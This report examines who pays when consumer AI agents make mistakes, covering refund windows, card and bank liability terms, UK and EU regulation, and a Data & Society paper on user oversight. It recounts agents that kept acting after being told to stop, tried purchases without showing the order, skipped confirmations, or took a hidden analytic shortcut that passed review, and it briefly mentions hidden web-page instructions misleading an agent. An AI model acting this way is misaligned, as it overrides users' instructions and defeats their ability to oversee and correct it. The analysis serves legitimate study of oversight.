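The 14-day right has exceptions, including fresh food and hotel bookings for fixed dates. Groceries and travel are among the main things Muse offers to buy, so the right won't cover many of its orders. The right also protects only consumers. If Ruth's agent orders too much paper for the shop, she is buying as a business and depends on the seller's returns policy.

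"Undo send" holds a message back for a few seconds. An agent that sends mail through its own connection to Gmail probably bypasses the delay, and even if it didn't, Ruth would have to be watching to cancel the message in time.

Most of these periods start when the agent acts, whether or not the user has noticed. If deletions happen evenly over time, the share she can still restore when she looks is

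share still restorable = time limit ÷ time between checks

up to a maximum of 100%. If Ruth looks through the trash once a week, she can restore everything. If she looks every 60 days, she can restore half. With a 30-second limit, even an hourly check would catch fewer than 1% of bad emails in time. A product could lengthen the limit instead. If the agent's emails waited in an outbox for an hour and Ruth looked at it every hour, she could stop any of them, though her customers would wait longer for answers.

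People seem warier of actions they can't undo. Law firm Lewis Silkin's summary *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

### Purchases the user did not intend

Suppose Ruth asks Muse to buy a small toaster for her own kitchen, and it orders a large one for £120. Her position depends on what went wrong.

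| What happened | Who is at fault | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used her card | The thief | A refund from the card company |
| The shop sent a broken toaster | The shop | A refund from the shop or, if it refuses, through the card company |
| The shop sent exactly what the agent ordered | Ruth, the agent's maker, or both | A return, if she is in time |

Payment law protects buyers fairly well against theft and faulty goods, but it gives little help when an agent orders the wrong thing from an honest shop. In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company share the seller's liability for purchases between £100 and £30,000. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) cites a warning from the consumer group Which? that it isn't yet known whether this protection covers purchases made through an AI platform. It is also unclear whether chargeback, the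 card networks' own refund procedure, applies. Even if both do, they mainly help against sellers who break their promises, rather than those who deliver what the agent ordered.

Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal note on American law, goes through the rules by type of payment.

| Payment | When the law treats it as authorised | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | The user gave the agent the login or card details, even if the agent then exceeded the user's wishes | Tell the bank that the agent's authority has ended, which protects against later payments |
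| Consumer credit card | The agent had authority, or appeared to have it | Dispute goods that the user didn't accept or that arrived different from what was agreed |
| Wire transfer or business payment order | The bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith | Very little, unless the bank broke the procedure |

A credit card therefore gives an American user the best chance of getting the money back, though the shop usually bears the loss if the dispute succeeds. According to Mondaq, the law on liability between users and banks is largely settled. The law is unclear on whether the agent's maker must pay when the agent exceeds its instructions. Few people would sue over a small purchase, so courts may take years to settle the question.

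In 2025 Visa told the NZ Herald that its existing rules applied to agents and that its zero liability policy still covered unauthorised purchases. But it added that storing payment details and enrolling in an AI service "may be considered consent for future purchases". The newspaper also described a test in which Amanda Williamson of Deloitte asked Perplexity's agent to order the ingredients for a pavlova, expecting it to show her the order first. The agent tried to buy them with a card saved with the supermarket, and failed only because the card had expired. Under Visa's wording, saving her card might have counted as consent to that purchase.

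Visa has since required companies whose agents make payments to register, verify the user's instruction, keep the agent within the limits the user set, and preserve records, according to Mondaq. American Express has gone further by promising to cover mistaken purchases. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* calls it the only credit card provider to do so. The promise covers registered agents, as The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* (2026) reports, so cardholders need to find out whether theirs is registered.

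Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that who bears the loss will often depend on who can prove what the agent had authority to do. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises people to keep a record of their instructions, spending limits and approvals, along with the receipts. But the agent's maker holds the fuller record. Matt Robb, the keyboard seller, found out what he had approved only by going through the records with Meta.

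An approval prompt gives Ruth a chance to stop the toaster order, but if she presses "approve" without noticing the size, her approval also becomes evidence that she wanted the order, which users may not expect. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an approval is weak evidence of what someone intended.

### What banks and agent makers put in their terms

From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms for online banking treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, this applies even when the agent exceeds the authority the customer gave it. The bank doesn't review what agents do. Customers have to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep proof that they did, and show it if the bank asks. They remain liable until the bank has been told.

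This is a demanding duty to supervise. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove she told the agent to stop but it carried on. Summer Yue's agent kept acting on her email after she told it to stop. Under the bank's rule, her messages to the agent wouldn't have been enough, because the bank wouldn't have known about them.

JPMorgan Chase also holds customers responsible for losses if they give an outside agent access to their accounts. Citi's terms do so even if the AI tool is hacked or leaks the customer's login details. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the retailer Target treats purchases by agents as authorised by the customer, and notes that terms like these don't automatically override federal consumer law. They may change less than the headlines suggest, since the law already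 presumes that many such payments are authorised. Citi's hacking clause seems the most open to challenge, because the customer never gave the hacker any authority.

Banks have reasons for caution, but they also compete with the agents they warn about. Realtid points out that banks are building their own agents, that Citi's new terms don't apply to Citi's agents, and that an outside agent could move savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. In September six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, published principles that describe the current allocation of liability as "unclear and inefficient", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

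Media Drum World reports that the British consumer regulator got Meta to promise "reasonable skill and care" in its UK terms for Muse. The promise sets a standard for how Meta runs the service but doesn't guarantee the result. In the same terms, Meta warns that Muse's output may be inaccurate and that it may not complete actions as intended. To get Meta to pay for the toaster, Ruth would probably have to show that the company had been careless, which is hard to do from outside.

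### What regulators have said

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has published the most on agents. Its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, makes a business responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Ruth is therefore responsible if her agent gives a customer false information about a price or a refund. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance doesn't directly settle what happens when Muse misreads an instruction from Ruth.

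The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published on the same day, comes closer to that question. It describes an imaginary agent that switches suppliers and buys things for a household. The paper suggests safeguards that include requiring confirmation of high-risk actions, keeping good records, and setting clear rules on liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. But these are illustrations, and the paper leaves open who should be liable.

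On 24 November, the day Muse arrived in the UK, the CMA (2026) said that existing consumer law applies to personal agents and that companies must describe them clearly and offer fair terms. Meta had already changed its terms after talks with the CMA. According to The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), Meta also agreed to report voluntarily to the data protection regulator, the ICO, as the product develops. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027 (Malcolm, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, 2026).

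The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has asked banks and other firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did (The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*). It also says Meta turned down a joint test of Muse before the launch. Meta says it has worked constructively with the regulators.

A different agent did go through the FCA's test scheme. Days before Muse's launch, it bought nine small pizzas under a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank that set a maximum for each payment and for each month. A limit enforced by the bank works even when the user isn't paying attention, but Muse pays with an ordinary card, which has no such limit built in.

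The UK regulators also issued tips for users, such as checking which tasks an agent may carry out without approval (LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*). In the United States, ConsumerAffairs passes on Federal Trade Commission advice about online shopping in general, which recommends paying by credit card and researching the seller. The main new EU law, the AI Act, isn't primarily about purchases.

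### Articles 14 and 4 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs that it is failing, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. Much of this would be useful in an email agent.

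However, the article doesn't apply to most everyday agents. A system is high-risk if it is for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. An agent that sorts mail or orders a toaster meets neither condition, but one that an employer uses to rank job applicants would probably be high-risk. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

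Even for high-risk systems, the duty hasn't started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It covers providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. Under the amended text, as quoted by 9am.works (2026), a site for freelancers, both "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems "on their behalf". They don't have "to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A second paragraph requires the Commission and the member states to support providers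 and deployers.

The earlier version required organisations to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy. The new one is still compulsory, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) classifies it as an obligation of means, meaning organisations must make an effort but don't have to achieve a particular result. The table shows what this would mean if Ruth lived in the EU.

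| Who uses the agent | Who owes a duty under Article 4 |
|---|---|
| An engineer at Meta who works on Muse | Meta |
| An employee who answers customers with the agent in Ruth's shop | Ruth, because her business is a deployer |
| Ruth, when she orders a toaster for her kitchen | Nobody |
| Ruth's mother, who lives with the heating rule | Nobody |

The last two rows follow from the Act's definition of a deployer, which leaves out people who use AI for personal purposes. The wording of Article 4 is narrower than Nama's description of it as covering everyone affected by AI systems. Article 4 therefore requires Meta to address its own staff's understanding of Muse, but not that of the people who connect their mailboxes.

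### "The Oversight Fallacy"

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, argues that companies rely on users to keep agents safe without making it possible for them to do so. One of its examples is OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT agent, which assured users that "you're always in control". The NZ Herald reported that in OpenAI's tests the agent asked for confirmation in only 91% of the cases where it should have.

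According to Passi and Singh, an agent can go wrong both when it turns the user's goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan, so failures are normal, and better models will make them rarer but won't eliminate them. Users therefore need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control its limits, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three. But a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work, so companies mostly supply prompts and stop buttons. When something goes wrong, the user gets the blame because they had a button to press. Passi and Singh call such users "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones", an existing term that compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

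Their main evidence is fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds of all the flies, but it used the speed of only one. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. In another example, from an earlier study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about two cities. Checking the answer in the log would have meant reading 7,230 words.

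The laboratory evidence supports the claim that oversight is difficult, even for experts who have time to do it. It is much weaker on blame, because nobody in these examples lost money or had to answer for an agent's mistake. The bank terms of autumn 2026, published after the paper, are better evidence there. Passi also took part in the interviews with developers at Microsoft, so the two works aren't fully independent.

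### The case for keeping the user in charge

One reply is that only the user knows what she wanted. Meta can't tell from "move Thursday's meeting" whether Ruth means the supplier or the staff, and no amount of testing would change that. Passi and Singh accept that users are necessary, and their laboratory also shows how hard it is to state everything in advance. The scientists argued over how much detail to put in a request, because the agent had to guess what a short one left out, while writing a very detailed one meant doing much of the agent's work.

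Some control is also better than none. Summer Yue stopped her agent late, but she still saved the rest of her mail. Suppose Ruth's agent gets one order in twenty wrong, and each wrong order costs her £120. The expected loss is £6 per order. If she caught 13.6% of the mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, an approval prompt would save her about 80p per order, which may be worth ten seconds of her time.

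But control and liability need separate answers, as the same numbers show. Suppose Meta refunded wrong orders that Ruth hadn't approved, but not those she had. The prompt would then prevent 80p of loss and shift the other £5.20 from Meta to her. Both replies are good reasons to let Ruth see the order before it goes out, but they don't show that she should pay for the mistakes she misses.

A stronger reason for leaving some of the loss with users is that they could abuse refunds. If Meta paid for every unwanted purchase, people could blame the agent for things they merely regretted buying, and they would have less reason to write clear instructions. American Express has evidently accepted this risk, at least for registered agents.

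### Comparing the remedies

| | Passi and Singh | Those who rely mainly on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Makers provide practical settings and explain what each one does | Users choose narrow permissions and spending limits |
| During the task | The agent shows the few signs that matter, in time to act | Users approve purchases and messages |
| After a mistake | Users can trace a result to the steps behind it; organisations can demand records and an independent review | Users keep evidence, return goods and dispute payments |
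| Who pays | Responsibility shared between makers and the organisations that use agents, with no rule for refunds | Mostly the user, under the new bank terms |

The first three rows are compatible. Ruth can set a spending limit only if Meta builds one, and she will make better use of an approval prompt if it shows the right sign. One of the biologists, for example, looked at a graph of a fly's left and right legs, which should move in turn. If they didn't, he knew that something earlier had gone wrong. A line such as "2 emails went to people you have never written to" might alert Ruth to a problem in the same way.

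Half of Passi and Singh's recommendations are for organisations that deploy agents. These organisations can negotiate for records and give an employee time to check them. A household can't do either. Regulators can make some of these demands on a household's behalf, as the CMA did with Meta's terms, but they can't look into every order.

A reasonable principle is that whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake should pay for it. If Ruth wrote only "buy a toaster", that person is Ruth. If she asked for a small one and got a large one, or if a hidden instruction on a web page misled the agent, it is probably the agent's maker. Applying this principle requires knowing what she asked for and what the agent did, so it depends on the records that Passi and Singh want makers to keep. A spending limit would simplify many cases. If Ruth had set a limit of £40 and the agent spent £120, nobody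 would need to work out what she meant by "small".
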